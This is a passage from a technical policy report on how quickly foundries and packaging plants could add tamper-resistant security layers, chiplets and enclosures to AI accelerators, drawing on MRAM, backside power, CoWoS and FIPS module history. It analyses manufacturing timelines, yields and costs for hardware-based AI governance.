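| TSMC 22 nm MRAM | Magnetic stack, 2–5 masks | Test chip at 45 nm, 2009 | 2020 | Wearables, 2020 | 11 | 5 |
| TSMC 16 nm MRAM | Magnetic stack | In development, 2019 | 2022; for cars, 2025 | Car chips, by May 2026 | 6–7 | 5 |
| TSMC 22 nm RRAM | Metal oxide | Risk production, 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 3 | 6 |
| TSMC 12 nm RRAM | Metal oxide | – | 2025 | – | – | 5 |
| Samsung 28 nm MRAM | Magnetic stack, from 3 masks | First customer, by 2017 | By 2019 | March 2019 | 2 or more | 4 |
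| Intel 22 nm MRAM and RRAM | Magnetic stack; tantalum oxide | Conference paper on MRAM, 2018 | "Production-ready", 2019 | None known | – | 4 |
| GlobalFoundries 22 nm MRAM | Magnetic stack | Prototypes planned for 2017 | – | Start date unclear | – | 4 or more |

TSMC took eleven years to get from a first demonstration of embedded MRAM to volume production. *45nm low power CMOS logic compatible embedded STT MRAM utilizing a reverse-connection* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2009) describes memory blocks of up to 32 megabits built into a standard 45-nanometre process, which the researchers believed to be the first demonstration of its kind. Most of the following years were spent on the material. TSMC reported that by the end of 2018 the 22-nanometre version had passed a 168-hour life test, about a sixth of the 1,000 hours in JEDEC's main test. TSMC completed qualification and started volume production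 in 2020. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, later found the memory in a Fitbit band, as it describes in *TSMC 22ULL eMRAM Die removed from Ambiq™ Apollo4*.

A new material has also reached a small AI chip. Gyrfalcon, a start-up that designs AI accelerators, may have been the first adopter of TSMC's MRAM, according to MRAM-Info's *Tohoku University researchers develop the world's fastest STT-MRAM*. The accelerator is a 22-nanometre chip, so it provides little evidence about a 3-nanometre process.

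RRAM uses simpler materials than MRAM. Intel's version consists mainly of tantalum oxide, an electrode and a layer that absorbs oxygen. Yet RRAM did not reach customers any sooner. TSMC says it started risk production at 22 nanometres in 2019 and that several customers began volume production in 2022. At 28 nanometres, it says production began in 2020, two years before it reported customers' products in volume. A foundry can therefore have a step ready well before anyone sells many chips made with it.

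Intel may never have got past that point with its RRAM and MRAM, since no volume product with either memory is publicly known. Before Intel presented its MRAM, Clarke cautioned in *IEDM* that a conference paper does not guarantee a commercial offer. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Expands 22FFL With Production-Ready RRAM and MRAM on FinFET* reports that both memories worked in more than 99.9% of bits, but this figure is a limited guide to the yield of a security layer. At 99.9%, a memory of 32 million bits would have 32,000 faulty ones. Spare cells and error correction can hide many of these faults, but they cannot hide a break in a single-wire mesh.

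eeNews Europe's *TSMC to offer embedded ReRAM in 2019* reported that GlobalFoundries had planned prototypes for 2017 and volume production for 2018. SemiWiki summarises 2019 results in which the company's 40-megabit memory survived 400 °C wiring steps and five rounds of soldering. A month later, Lammers (2020) claimed in *For IoT and Automotive Applications, Embedded MRAM Promises Cost-Effective and Low-Power Solution* that GlobalFoundries led its rivals in reliability and manufacturing experience, but he was writing on the company's own website. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) does count GlobalFoundries among the companies with commercial products.

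Samsung shipped its first MRAM product in March 2019. Samsung (2019) said it had overcome "complicated challenges of new materials" and described the memory as a module inserted into the chip's wiring with few added layers. Arm says the memory needs at least three added masks. The transistors stay the same, so customers who do not want the memory can ignore it, as they could an optional tamper mesh.

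Samsung's later dates are more encouraging. MRAM-Info's *Samsung on track to start 14 nm eMRAM production* reported that the company planned to have MRAM ready for mass production at 14 nanometres by the end of 2024, at 8 in 2026 and at 5 in 2027. Samsung has since finished developing the 8-nanometre version and considers its yields suitable for mass production, according to MRAM-Info's *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process*. In June 2026, Borecraft's *Samsung secures a 5nm MRAM cell barely four months after its 8nm* (2026) reported a working 5-nanometre cell and gave 2027 for mass production, though MRAM-Info has given both the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. If the 2027 date holds, the intervals between versions will have been about five years, two years and one year. The 5-nanometre date is still a plan, and readiness for production doesn't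 guarantee a product, but it makes sense that a foundry would move a material to new processes faster once it knows how to deposit and etch it.

The gap of four to six generations overstates the technical difficulty. MRAM's main buyers make wearables and microcontrollers for cars, and few of those products need a leading-edge node. TSMC had little reason to move MRAM to 5 nanometres quickly, because its customers at that node were designing phone processors and accelerators that had no use for it. But an accelerator with a compulsory tamper layer would need that layer at the leading edge from the start, and no foundry has yet shown that it can introduce a material as difficult as a magnetic stack at such a node.

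### Backside power: one change at a time

In an ordinary chip, the power and signal wires share limited space on the same side of the transistors. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side. After finishing the front, the foundry bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer for support, removes almost all of the original silicon, and builds the power wires on the exposed back.

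Intel calls its version PowerVia and wanted to introduce it together with a new transistor, RibbonFET. Trying both for the first time on one chip would have made it hard to tell which was causing a fault, so Intel first combined PowerVia with the proven transistors of its Intel 4 process. The test chip, Blue Sky Creek, had two dies with four small processor cores each. Compared with a similar design without PowerVia, the drop in supply voltage under load was more than 30% smaller and the clock frequency was 6% higher, according to *Intel PowerVia Technology* (2023). In parts of the chip, standard circuits filled more than 90% of the area.

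The paper calls the process "high-yielding", and Intel's press release mentions "solid yield and reliability metrics", but neither phrase quantifies the yield. The test dies were also only 33.2 square millimetres. AnandTech's *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech* explains that Intel chose this size partly to avoid having to produce a large working die. If the defect density were 0.5 per square centimetre, then by the Poisson model exp(−0.332 × 0.5) = 85% of the test dies would work, but only exp(−8 × 0.5) = 1.8% of the 8-square-centimetre dies that accelerators use. A test chip for a tamper layer should therefore include some test structures as large as the real die, even if they contain no working circuits.

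Finding faults was probably the hardest part. Engineers normally examine a faulty chip's transistors from the side without wiring, but PowerVia has wiring on both sides. Intel had to redevelop many of its methods, and tested them by hiding deliberate errors in the chip without telling the validation team, which found them. A tamper layer on the back of an accelerator would block the same access deliberately, because its purpose is to stop people from looking in. The foundry could leave the layer off some wafers to diagnose ordinary faults, but this wouldn't help with faults that the layer itself causes. Hidden errors would also be a good way to test whether inspectors notice a damaged mesh.

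Intel publicly announced PowerVia in 2021. In 2023, Intel's *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance* still gave 2024 as the date for the first node with PowerVia, 20A. Intel dropped 20A before it reached any product and introduced PowerVia with the new transistor on 18A. The first 18A processors arrived around the end of 2025, more than four years after the public announcement.

TSMC put the two changes on different nodes. Its 2-nanometre node, N2, introduced the new transistor but kept the power wires on the front. Digitimes reported that mass production began in the fourth quarter of 2025. Hutcheson (2026), in *TSMC's N2 Production Launch*, describes limiting N2 to one major change as a way to manage risk. TSMC had planned to add backside power to N2P, a variant due in 2026, but in 2024 it moved the feature to another node, A16. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for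 Late 2026* says the reasons were not entirely clear. EEDesignIt's *TSMC Unveils 1.6nm Process Technology* attributes the move to cost and adds that TSMC's design is more complex than PowerVia.

TSMC has finished developing A16 and will begin mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4* (2026). Android Authority reports the same but attributes it to one Taiwanese newspaper, so the two reports may not be independent. Earlier in the year, the newsletter Supply Side AI (2026) claimed that TSMC had moved A16 to 2027. The disagreement matters little to chip buyers, because EEDesignIt expected the first A16 products in 2027 even on the original schedule.

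Foundries' own forecasts for these layers have been too optimistic:

| Milestone | Forecast date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 22 nm MRAM, production | 2019 | 2020 |
| TSMC 16 nm MRAM, qualification | 2021 | 2022 |
| TSMC 16 nm MRAM, automotive qualification | 2023 | 2025 |
| Intel backside power, first node in production | 2024 | 2025 |
| TSMC backside power, production | 2026 | Late 2026 or 2027 |

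The four milestones that the companies have reached came one or two years late. Some of these forecasts looked only a year ahead. TSMC's report on 2018 gave 2019 for MRAM, and its report on 2020 gave 2021 for the 16-nanometre qualification. Five cases is a small sample, but anyone who writes a deadline for a new layer into an agreement should allow for at least a year's delay after the foundry says the layer is nearly ready.

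### Antifuses: a new port for every node

An antifuse cell contains an ordinary transistor, and a high voltage can permanently puncture its gate insulator. Foundries try to prevent such breakdown elsewhere on the chip. Synopsys, which sells antifuse memory at more than a dozen foundries and has shipped over ten billion units, says the cell needs no extra mask layers or process steps. Its paper *Scalability, Security and Reliability with One-Time Programmable Non-Volatile Memory* notes that older one-time-programmable memories, which trap charge on an isolated gate, need extra masks.

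Even so, designers have to redesign the memory for each node, because its behaviour depends on the exact transistor. According to Synopsys' *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP*, the cells deliver much less current on the newest nodes than on earlier ones, which makes them harder to read. The programming circuit has to supply enough current at high voltage without taking up too much area, and it has to work quickly because tester time costs money.

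eMemory, a Taiwanese vendor, has qualified its antifuse memory separately on TSMC's N7, N6, N5, N4P and N3P. N6 follows N7's design rules closely and N4P is an enhancement of N5, and eMemory still announced a new qualification each time. For N4P, eMemory sent a test design to TSMC in January 2023, and eMemory (2024) announced the qualification a year later. The N3P qualification followed in June 2025, as eMemory (2025) reported. TSMC had started volume production of N4P in 2023 and of N3P in 2024, so this vendor's memory arrived roughly a year after the node. Designers who want a governance feature with antifuses on the first chips of a new node may have to find a vendor that starts earlier.

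Capacity is a tighter limit for the larger schemes. On N3P, eMemory's memory holds up to 4K × 40 bits, or 163,840 bits. One such memory could store the licence counters for about 80 of Petrie's security blocks, but his variant with secret lists needs ten million bits, which would take 62 of these memories. Self-destruction by millions of scattered antifuses would require developing and qualifying a different product.

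### Capacitors: a new layer at the leading edge

When millions of transistors switch at once, the supply voltage dips. A nearby capacitor can supply charge faster than a distant power source, so foundries build capacitors into the upper wiring from thin metal plates separated by an insulator. These metal-insulator-metal capacitors add layers over much of the die, and foundries have introduced them on leading nodes without a generation's delay.

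TSMC has repeatedly improved its on-die capacitors. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Shares More Info on 2nm*, one version held four times as much charge per unit of area as its predecessor, and the version for N2 more than doubled that again, an increase of more than eightfold in total. N2 went into volume production in 2025. Between these two versions, TSMC added a high-density capacitor to N4X, its first process designed mainly for high-performance computing, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Details N4X Process for HPC*. The version for 3 nanometres has three plates, and SemiWiki lists it among several small changes that added up to a large gain in speed.

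The layer's plates make the surface uneven, which leaves less room for error when making the layers above. They can also affect nearby copper wiring. But the foundry can use insulators similar to those already in its transistors, and deposit and etch them with familiar tools.

A mesh in a copy of an existing metal layer would be about as demanding as the capacitors, since it would sit at a similar height and need no exotic material. It would tolerate defects less well, though, because a chip can lose a small part of its capacitance and still be sold.

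### Why some layers arrived faster

MRAM had a slow start in large part because heat and etching steps that ordinary wiring tolerates damaged its magnetic stack, and because it needed tools that logic factories did not have. Capacitors avoided both problems. But a layer can reach leading-edge chips even if its process is difficult. Backside power required wafer bonding, extreme thinning and new ways of finding faults, and it still reached Intel's newest node within about five years of its announcement.

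Backside power had a large commercial return. A16 makes chips 8 to 10% faster than N2P at the same power, or cuts their power by 15 to 20% at the same speed, according to Design & Reuse. Every designer of large processors can sell that improvement. RRAM was easier to make than MRAM, but customers' volume products still came two years after its 22-nanometre qualification. Demand seems to have mattered at least as much to adoption as manufacturing difficulty.

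The number of customers also matters. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, and few of those customers would order a tamper layer unless governments required or paid for it. With that support, a mesh made from familiar metal could plausibly reach production as fast as the capacitors did. Funding would help nanothermite less, because nobody has yet built its equivalent of the 2009 MRAM test chip, and TSMC needed nine years after that chip to get MRAM through a 168-hour life test.

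Designers of governance features could save time by using layers that foundries develop for performance. Chips with backside power already have metal wiring on the back of the die, so a designer could draw a mesh there without a new layer if the power wires leave enough room. At a conference in 2025, TSMC demonstrated films of aluminium nitride, an insulator, for cooling stacked chips. The films were less than half a micrometre thick, with a thermal conductivity of up to 100 watts per metre-kelvin. Such a film could also insulate a tamper track on the back of an accelerator. At the B200's heat flow, it would raise the temperature by less than 0.01 °C, compared with 38 °C for ten micrometres of ordinary polymer.

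## The production record of new packaging steps

A designer can keep a new layer out of the wafer process by adding it when the finished dies are packaged. This avoids the foundry's contamination rules and the 400 °C wiring steps. But advanced packaging is changing quickly, and its newest versions have caused problems even for NVIDIA and TSMC, which had strong commercial reasons to make them work.

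### How a plant assembles an accelerator

The logic dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin sheet that carries the fine wires between them. In CoWoS-S, the interposer is one large piece of silicon. In CoWoS-L, it is mostly organic material, and small silicon bridges embedded in it carry the densest wiring. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) covers a B200 from a Supermicro server. The B200's bridge-based package joins the two GPU dies to eight memory stacks.

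The details differ between versions, but the plant works roughly in this order:

| Step | What the plant does | Feature that could enter here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interposer | Makes the wiring and, in CoWoS-L, embeds the bridges | Security circuits in the interposer or a bridge |
| 2. Die attach | Solders tested logic dies face down onto tiny bumps | Security chiplet |
| 3. Memory | Places finished memory stacks beside the logic | Guarantee processor inside a stack |
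| 4. Underfill and moulding | Fills the gaps around the bumps with resin, surrounds the dies with moulding compound and grinds the top flat | Sensing track on the backs of the dies |
| 5. Substrate | Cuts the interposers apart and solders each to a larger base | Capacitors, and contacts for a mesh |
| 6. Lid | Adds thermal material and a lid, or a stiffening ring that leaves the silicon bare for the cooler | Sealed lid with a mesh |
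| 7. Test | Runs the package hot and at full speed | First reading of the mesh, writing of keys |

The plant attaches a security chiplet early in packaging, so if it checks the bonds before adding the memory, a bad bond wastes only the logic. It fits a sealed lid when the package already holds everything of value, and by the earlier calculation a 1% loss at that step adds about $59 to the cost of each good accelerator. But the lid leaves the first four steps unchanged. The plant should test the package both before and after fitting the lid, because engineers can't easily open a sealed package to look for a fault.

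Heat causes much of the difficulty in packaging. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length per degree, and a typical organic substrate by about 15. When a package cools by 200 °C after soldering, the substrate would shrink by 0.24% more than the silicon if it were free to move. Over 5 centimetres, the difference is 0.12 millimetres, more than the width of the bumps between die and interposer. Solder and resin hold the parts together, so the package bends instead (warpage). A mesh, a sealed lid or an extra chiplet changes how the package bends, so the plant would have to measure warpage again for each.

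### Four years from announcement to product

Xilinx introduced silicon interposers to the market in programmable chips, which it began shipping in 2011 and brought to volume production with TSMC in 2013. NVIDIA's first data-centre GPU on CoWoS, the P100, followed in 2016.

TSMC needed the bridge version of CoWoS because thin silicon is brittle and large interposers are hard to handle. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2024) puts the practical limit of CoWoS-S at about 3.5 times the largest area a lithography tool can print, the size AMD used for its MI300 accelerator. TSMC presented the bridges in 2020, and the first high-volume product to use them, Blackwell, went into large-scale production at the end of 2024.

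SoIC, TSMC's method for stacking dies without solder, took about as long. The plant polishes two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together and heats them so that copper pads a few micrometres wide fuse. TSMC announced SoIC in 2018. In June 2021, AMD showed a processor with a cache die bonded on top, and it sold the first server and desktop versions in spring 2022. AMD launched the MI300, an AI accelerator that combines SoIC with CoWoS, in December 2023.

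CoWoS-L and SoIC each took about four years, even with eager customers. A sealed lid is mechanically simpler than either, so four years looks more like a cautious planning figure for it than a minimum. The comparison is of little use for a lid that also has to detect attacks, because neither step had to do anything similar.

AMD shortened its own part of the work by including the vertical connections for the cache in the processor dies it launched in 2020, more than a year before any product used them. An accelerator designer could likewise include contacts and a sensing circuit for a mesh in one generation of chips, sell those chips without the mesh, and begin fitting the mesh once the packaging plant is ready. The unused circuit would take up very little area.

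AMD also had to deal with heat, so it put the cache die above the processor's existing cache and plain silicon above the hot cores. The first desktop version ran at up to 4.5 gigahertz, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary model. In 2024 AMD reversed the stack, putting the cores next to the cooler. A security chiplet could go underneath in the same way, but a mesh that protects the back of the die has to stay on the side facing the cooler.

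### Blackwell in 2024

NVIDIA has given only a short account of its problems with Blackwell. Its *Form 8-K* of 28 August 2024 disclosed that the company had changed the GPU's mask "to improve production yield". NVIDIA had shipped samples between May and July, and planned to start the production ramp in the quarter from November to January. Its gross margin had fallen from 78.4% to 75.1% in one quarter, which it attributed mainly to write-downs of low-yielding Blackwell material and to a larger share of new products. On revenue of $30 billion, the fall amounts to about $1 billion, but NVIDIA did not divide it between the two causes.

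On the call with analysts, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said no functional changes had been necessary, Quartz reported. According to TechCentral, he said in October that the chip had worked but a design flaw had lowered its yield. He called the flaw "100% Nvidia's fault" and said TSMC had helped to fix it.

The filing doesn't mention CoWoS-L, so this account of its role relies on analysts and journalists. Three weeks before the filing, Patel and colleagues wrote that packaging problems at TSMC and in NVIDIA's design were limiting supply. NVIDIA and TSMC were aiming for more than a million chips a quarter with a package that nobody had made in high volume. The dies, bridges, interposer and substrate expanded by different amounts, which caused warpage. The bridges between the two GPU dies carry 10 terabytes of data a second, so the plant also had to place them very accurately.

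Patel and colleagues also reported, as rumours, that NVIDIA had to redesign the bridges and was changing the GPU's top few metal layers and bump layout. They considered these changes a primary cause of a delay of several months. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* also attributes the delay to CoWoS-L, but it refers readers to SemiAnalysis for the details, so it is weak as independent confirmation. Fortune (2024) mentioned the mask change alongside an earlier report by The Information of a design flaw.

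The two accounts fit together well because new top metal layers need new masks, could relieve mechanical stress at the bumps, and needn't change what the chip computes. New top layers would also help explain the quick recovery, since a foundry can hold wafers before adding those layers and then finish them with the new masks. NVIDIA, however, has not confirmed which layers it changed, so the link to CoWoS-L is likely but not established.

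If the link is real, it matters for level 4 features because a problem in the package forced the designer to change the die. A stiff mesh or a sealed lid could also force a die change by making the package bend differently. A company that plans such a lid for a finished accelerator should therefore leave time for at least one change to the upper masks.

The length of Blackwell's delay depends on which planned date it is measured from. TechCentral counts from an earlier promise to ship in the second quarter, while Fortune notes that the fourth quarter was still within the announced second half of the year. For the largest servers, Culpium gives an initial date of early November, which moved to January and then to the first week of December, an expected delay of about a month.

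According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA also planned a fallback version with a single GPU die, which the older CoWoS-S process or other packaging companies could handle. An accelerator maker whose mesh failed in production would likewise want to sell a version without it. That would be illegal under an agreement that requires the mesh, and the pressure to grant an exception would be very strong. The parties would do well to agree beforehand on what happens in that case.

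### The 2025 and 2026 generations

Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA's main accelerator of 2025, kept the two-die package and added taller memory stacks. Rubin, the 2026 generation, again joins two GPU dies and eight memory stacks. Hardwareluxx's *Quad-Die-Package* describes the arrangement as identical to Blackwell's except for the type of memory, and says deliveries are planned to start in the second half of 2026. In August, NVIDIA (2026) described Vera Rubin, the platform built on these chips, as "now in full production".

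The larger Rubin Ultra, which NVIDIA had planned for 2027 with four GPU dies in one package, did much worse. At the same curvature, a package twice as long bows four times as much. Hardwareluxx reported in March 2026 that the four-die version had warped and that some dies no longer made full contact with the substrate. A few micrometres of warping are enough to cause this. In June, Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version.

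The most detailed account is the hardest to check because it relies on unnamed sources. In *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*, Ohara (2026) writes that the first Rubin Ultra prototypes failed early in the year. The interposer had warped in several directions, dies had come away from the wiring, and wires inside the interposer had separated. NVIDIA and TSMC revised the design and built a second round of prototypes, which also failed. NVIDIA has not confirmed any of this, but Ohara points out that Rubin Ultra was missing from the roadmap NVIDIA showed in June. He expects NVIDIA to reuse the name for a different configuration.

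One remedy would be to stiffen the interposer with a material such as glass cloth. Ohara's sources consider this impractical within CoWoS and expect it to require a different process that builds packages on large panels. If they are right, this seemingly minor fix would mean changing the whole assembly line.

The generation that kept its predecessor's mechanical design reached production on time, and the one that doubled the number of dies apparently did not. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Intel's experience of introducing backside power separately from its new transistor. A packaging plant would be most likely to succeed with a mesh if it added the mesh to a package it already makes in volume and changed nothing else in that generation.

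### Keeping special steps off the main die

A designer could put the security functions on a separate piece of silicon and leave the most advanced die mostly unchanged. This silicon could be a chiplet beside the accelerator or an active interposer, which contains transistors as well as wires. It could be made on an older node, which may already offer the antifuse memory, sensor circuits or high-voltage transistors the feature needs.

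Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues designed such an interposer in *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020). Their system has 64 small Arm processor cores on four chiplets, and four more chiplets with a megabyte of memory each. The design treats all eight chiplets as untrusted. Every message between a core and a memory has to pass through the interposer, which a trusted factory makes on an older process.

A monitor in front of each memory holds a list of rules. Some rules specify which core may read or write which addresses, and the monitor rejects any request that matches no rule. Others block particular data, such as a secret key, from going to shared memory. The interposer also attaches each core's identity to its messages, so a malicious core can't send messages under another core's identity. In one simulation, core 2 sends a request to overwrite a result belonging to core 1, and the monitor blocks the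 request before it reaches the memory and returns an error.

Nabeel and colleagues laid out the system with and without the security circuits:

| Measure | Without security | With security | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest signal path (nanoseconds) | 9.72 | 9.83 | +1.1% |
| Power (milliwatts) | 266.4 | 300.9 | +13% |
| Total wire length (metres) | 30.5 | 40.5 | +33% |
| Interposer area (square millimetres) | 6.24 | 6.24 | none |

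The interposer's area stays the same because the chiplets on top determine its size, and it had empty space between its wires. These figures are for 16 rules of each kind per monitor. Each time the number of rules doubled, most of the overhead roughly doubled too.

The results come from simulation and layout software, not working chips. The chiplets follow a commercial 65-nanometre process, but the interposer uses a 90-nanometre library that Synopsys created for teaching, so no factory could make it as drawn. All parts also run at the same voltage. A 3-nanometre accelerator and an interposer on an old node would need voltage-conversion circuits between them. These circuits are common but add some delay.

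Speed is a much bigger obstacle. Each monitor's slowest path takes 9.83 nanoseconds, so it can check about 102 million 32-bit words a second, or 0.41 gigabytes. Blackwell's two dies exchange 10 terabytes a second, which would take about 25,000 such monitors to check. A realistic design would therefore monitor a slower connection, such as the accelerator's network port, where Petrie and Aarne chose to put their guarantee processor. That port carries up to 800 gigabits a second, or 100 gigabytes, which is 1% of the traffic between the dies. A monitor 512 bits wide could keep up with that at about 1.6 gigahertz.

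A full-size active interposer would also have a yield problem. It would measure 30 square centimetres, 3.5 times the printable area of 8.58 square centimetres. If transistors covered all of it and an old process had a defect density of 0.05 per square centimetre, only exp(−30 × 0.05) = 22% would work. If the transistors were confined to one square centimetre, 95% would work, as long as the coarse wires elsewhere rarely failed. Nabeel and colleagues suggest making only a small active chip instead, supported by a bridge technology such as Intel's EMIB. According to SemiAnalysis, Intel plans to add capabilities to the bridge itself in its next version, EMIB-T, though not necessarily security circuits.

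For an AI agreement, a small chiplet looks more practical than either kind of interposer. If it measured 10 square millimetres, 99.5% of dies would work at the same defect density. The foundry has already qualified the memory option and the transistors, and the designer can test the chiplet for years before the accelerator exists. Correcting a mistake requires new masks at 28 nanometres rather than 3, which cost perhaps a fortieth as much. The same chiplet could serve several accelerators. Rival states might also find it easier to trust, because many more countries can make or inspect chips on an old node than on a new one.

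Nabeel and colleagues argue against a separate security chiplet because all communication would have to pass through it, creating a bottleneck. This is a good objection for their system, in which cores constantly share memory, but it is much weaker if the chiplet checks only network traffic or licences.

A manufacturer could also assemble a few thousand accelerators without the chiplet. Petrie and Aarne note that when the guarantee processor shares a die with the accelerator, nobody can divert some of the chips before the processor is added. To prevent a manufacturer from omitting a separate chiplet, the main die must be designed not to work until it receives a valid signed message from the chiplet. That lock is a level 1 circuit like the ones in Petrie's off-switch, so the main die still needs some new design work but no new material.

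The link between the two dies is also exposed. An attacker could eavesdrop on it or replace the chiplet with a copy that approves everything. Encrypting the link prevents eavesdropping and helps against replacement, but the main die then needs its own secret. It could derive one from the start-up state of its ordinary memory cells, as Intrinsic ID's products do, so it would not need antifuses on the newest node. A laboratory that can open the package and probe the accelerator's own wiring could still defeat the lock. Nabeel and colleagues exclude physical attacks by the user because they assume that the user is honest and the chip supplier is the suspect. Under an AI agreement the user is a suspect too, so the chiplet would need a mesh or an enclosure around it.

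The remaining drawbacks are moderate. Ten square millimetres is 0.6% of the area of the B200's logic dies, and a chiplet with a slow link doesn't have to occupy the valuable edge next to the memory. The extra step of bonding the chiplet should also be easier than bonding a memory stack, because the chiplet needs hundreds of connections rather than thousands and can use larger bumps.

### What certified enclosures have shown

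Sealed modules with tamper sensors have been in commercial production for decades. Banks use them to protect the cryptographic keys that secure customers' PINs. The US government certifies such modules under a standard called FIPS 140, whose highest level of physical protection is level 4. *Tamper Resistance*, by the security researcher Ross Anderson, traces their development.

IBM needed several generations to reach that level. In the mid-1980s it wound thin nichrome wire around a device and embedded the wire in epoxy, but an attacker could expose the wire by slow sandblasting and then bridge it. The IBM 4753 of 1991 had a membrane printed with conductive ink. In 1998 its successor, the 4758, became the first commercial product to reach level 4. Its urethane sheet contains four overlapping zigzag conductors, which are chemically so similar to the material around them that an attacker who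 cuts into the sheet has difficulty finding them. Inside the sheet, an aluminium shield blocks radio signals that could reveal the keys.

Anderson and his students tried to break the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. They did extract keys and PINs by sending the module permitted commands in an order that its software designers had not foreseen. This is strong evidence that a company can manufacture a very good enclosure, since the attackers were skilled and published their successes against other products. It doesn't show that the enclosure would withstand a state, which can buy hundreds of modules and destroy them while practising attacks. Anderson also warns of a huge gap between certification levels 3 and 4, and experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. An agreement that asks only for a "certified" enclosure would allow a level 3 device.

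Even a good enclosure can fail to protect keys if the memory inside holds them too long after losing power. Below about −20 °C, ordinary on-chip memory can hold data for seconds without power, so an attacker could freeze the module, cut the power, break through the mesh and read the keys. The better modules have temperature alarms to prevent this, but aircraft holds can be as cold as −40 °C, which could set off the alarms during shipping. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that didn't work when they arrived. Memory that has held the same key for years can also retain an imprint of it. In one security module, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values at power-up. To avoid this, a guarantee processor that keeps one key for the life of an accelerator would have to move or alter the stored bits from time to time.

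Some makers of military equipment put memory chips in steel cans with a thermite charge sized to destroy the chip without releasing gas from the can. This is a precedent for Petrie and Aarne's nanothermite, but only as a packaging step for small, cool chips, because the can would block an accelerator's cooler.

Cooling is the main reason these modules can't simply be made larger. A plug-in card of the 4758's generation could draw at most about 25 watts from a standard slot. If that heat passed through 3 millimetres of urethane with a surface of 200 square centimetres, the inside would be about 19 °C warmer than the outside. At 1,200 watts, the difference through the same layer would be 900 °C. Liquid cooling would have to replace the potting that makes the module so hard to open.

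At the scale of a rack, the pipes become a weak point because they are wide enough to admit a tool or a camera. Patel and colleagues put the power density of NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack at about 125 kilowatts. Removing all this heat with water that warms by 10 °C would take about 3 litres per second. At a flow speed of 2 metres per second, the inlet and the outlet would each need to be more than 4 centimetres wide. A heat exchanger in the wall avoids open pipes but adds another temperature step.

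Repair is the other limit. Maintenance staff could open the lid of the early modules, which erased the keys, and the owner's staff then reloaded them. A maintenance engineer could therefore disable a sensor on one visit and steal the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products kept batteries and other serviceable parts outside the sealed core. An AI rack could do the same with pumps, power supplies and coolant couplings, some of which leaked in early Blackwell racks, according to Patel and colleagues.

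The accelerators have to stay inside the sealed rack, and they fail too. Patel and colleagues report that NVIDIA recommends keeping at least one tray of each rack in reserve for this reason, which is four accelerators in the 72-GPU rack. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack would use up this reserve in about 13 months, and keeping it closed for five years would take about 16 spares. At roughly $32,000 each, these would cost half a million dollars per rack. Most operators would prefer a smaller enclosure around each tray, so that they could replace a failed tray as a unit and send it to a workshop where inspectors watch the repair.

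An enclosure also has to fit the rack, and rack designs are not settled. SemiAnalysis claims that NVIDIA's next rack, Kyber, is late because of a large circuit board inside it, as reported in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). NVIDIA denies any delay, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). An enclosure maker who can't wait for the outcome would do better to start with the current Oberon rack, whose dimensions, pipes and cable openings are already known.

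## What TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC could offer

Any feature on the main die has to be made in a factory owned by one of a handful of companies. TSMC had 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung had 5.9%, according to 조 (2026) in *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다*. Intel is only starting to make its most advanced chips for other companies. SMIC, in Shanghai, works mostly for Chinese customers, and American export controls have cut China's AI chip designers off from the leading nodes at foundries elsewhere.

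The four companies are fairly open about schedules, and their announcements are the best evidence of what they intend to sell. They disclose much less about yield. Most yield figures in the press come from unnamed industry sources, usually without the chip size, so they support only rough comparisons.

| Process | Status in late 2026 | Power wires on the back of the die |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 family | Volume production | No |
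| TSMC N2 | Volume production since late 2025 | No |
| TSMC A16 | Ready for production in the second half of 2026 | Yes |
| TSMC A14 | Volume production due in 2028 | No |
| Samsung SF4 (4 nm) | Volume production | No |
| Samsung SF2 (2 nm) | Volume production in Korea; Texas due in 2027 | No |
| Samsung SF2Z | Due in 2027 | Yes |
| Intel 18A | Volume production | Yes |
| Intel 14A | Design kit 0.9; volume production due in 2028 | Yes |
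| SMIC N+2 and N+3 | Volume production | No |

### TSMC

TSMC makes NVIDIA's Blackwell chips on a version of its 5-nanometre process and the newer Rubin chips at 3 nanometres. AMD has chosen N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre process, for the main dies of its MI450 accelerators. In the third quarter of 2026, 3-nanometre chips overtook 5-nanometre chips as a share of TSMC's sales, at 33% to 28% (周, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, 2026). N2's share rose to 8%, from 3% a quarter earlier (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

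N3 looks like the best target for a mesh in an added metal layer. It has a mature design kit and years of yield data, and TSMC is still building factories for it. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 for volume production at the second Arizona factory and the first half of 2028 for an extra factory in Tainan. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, so a mesh developed for Blackwell's node could be ready just as capacity at that node shrinks. TSMC would still have to show that the mesh works at each factory, because a change of site can require new qualification tests.

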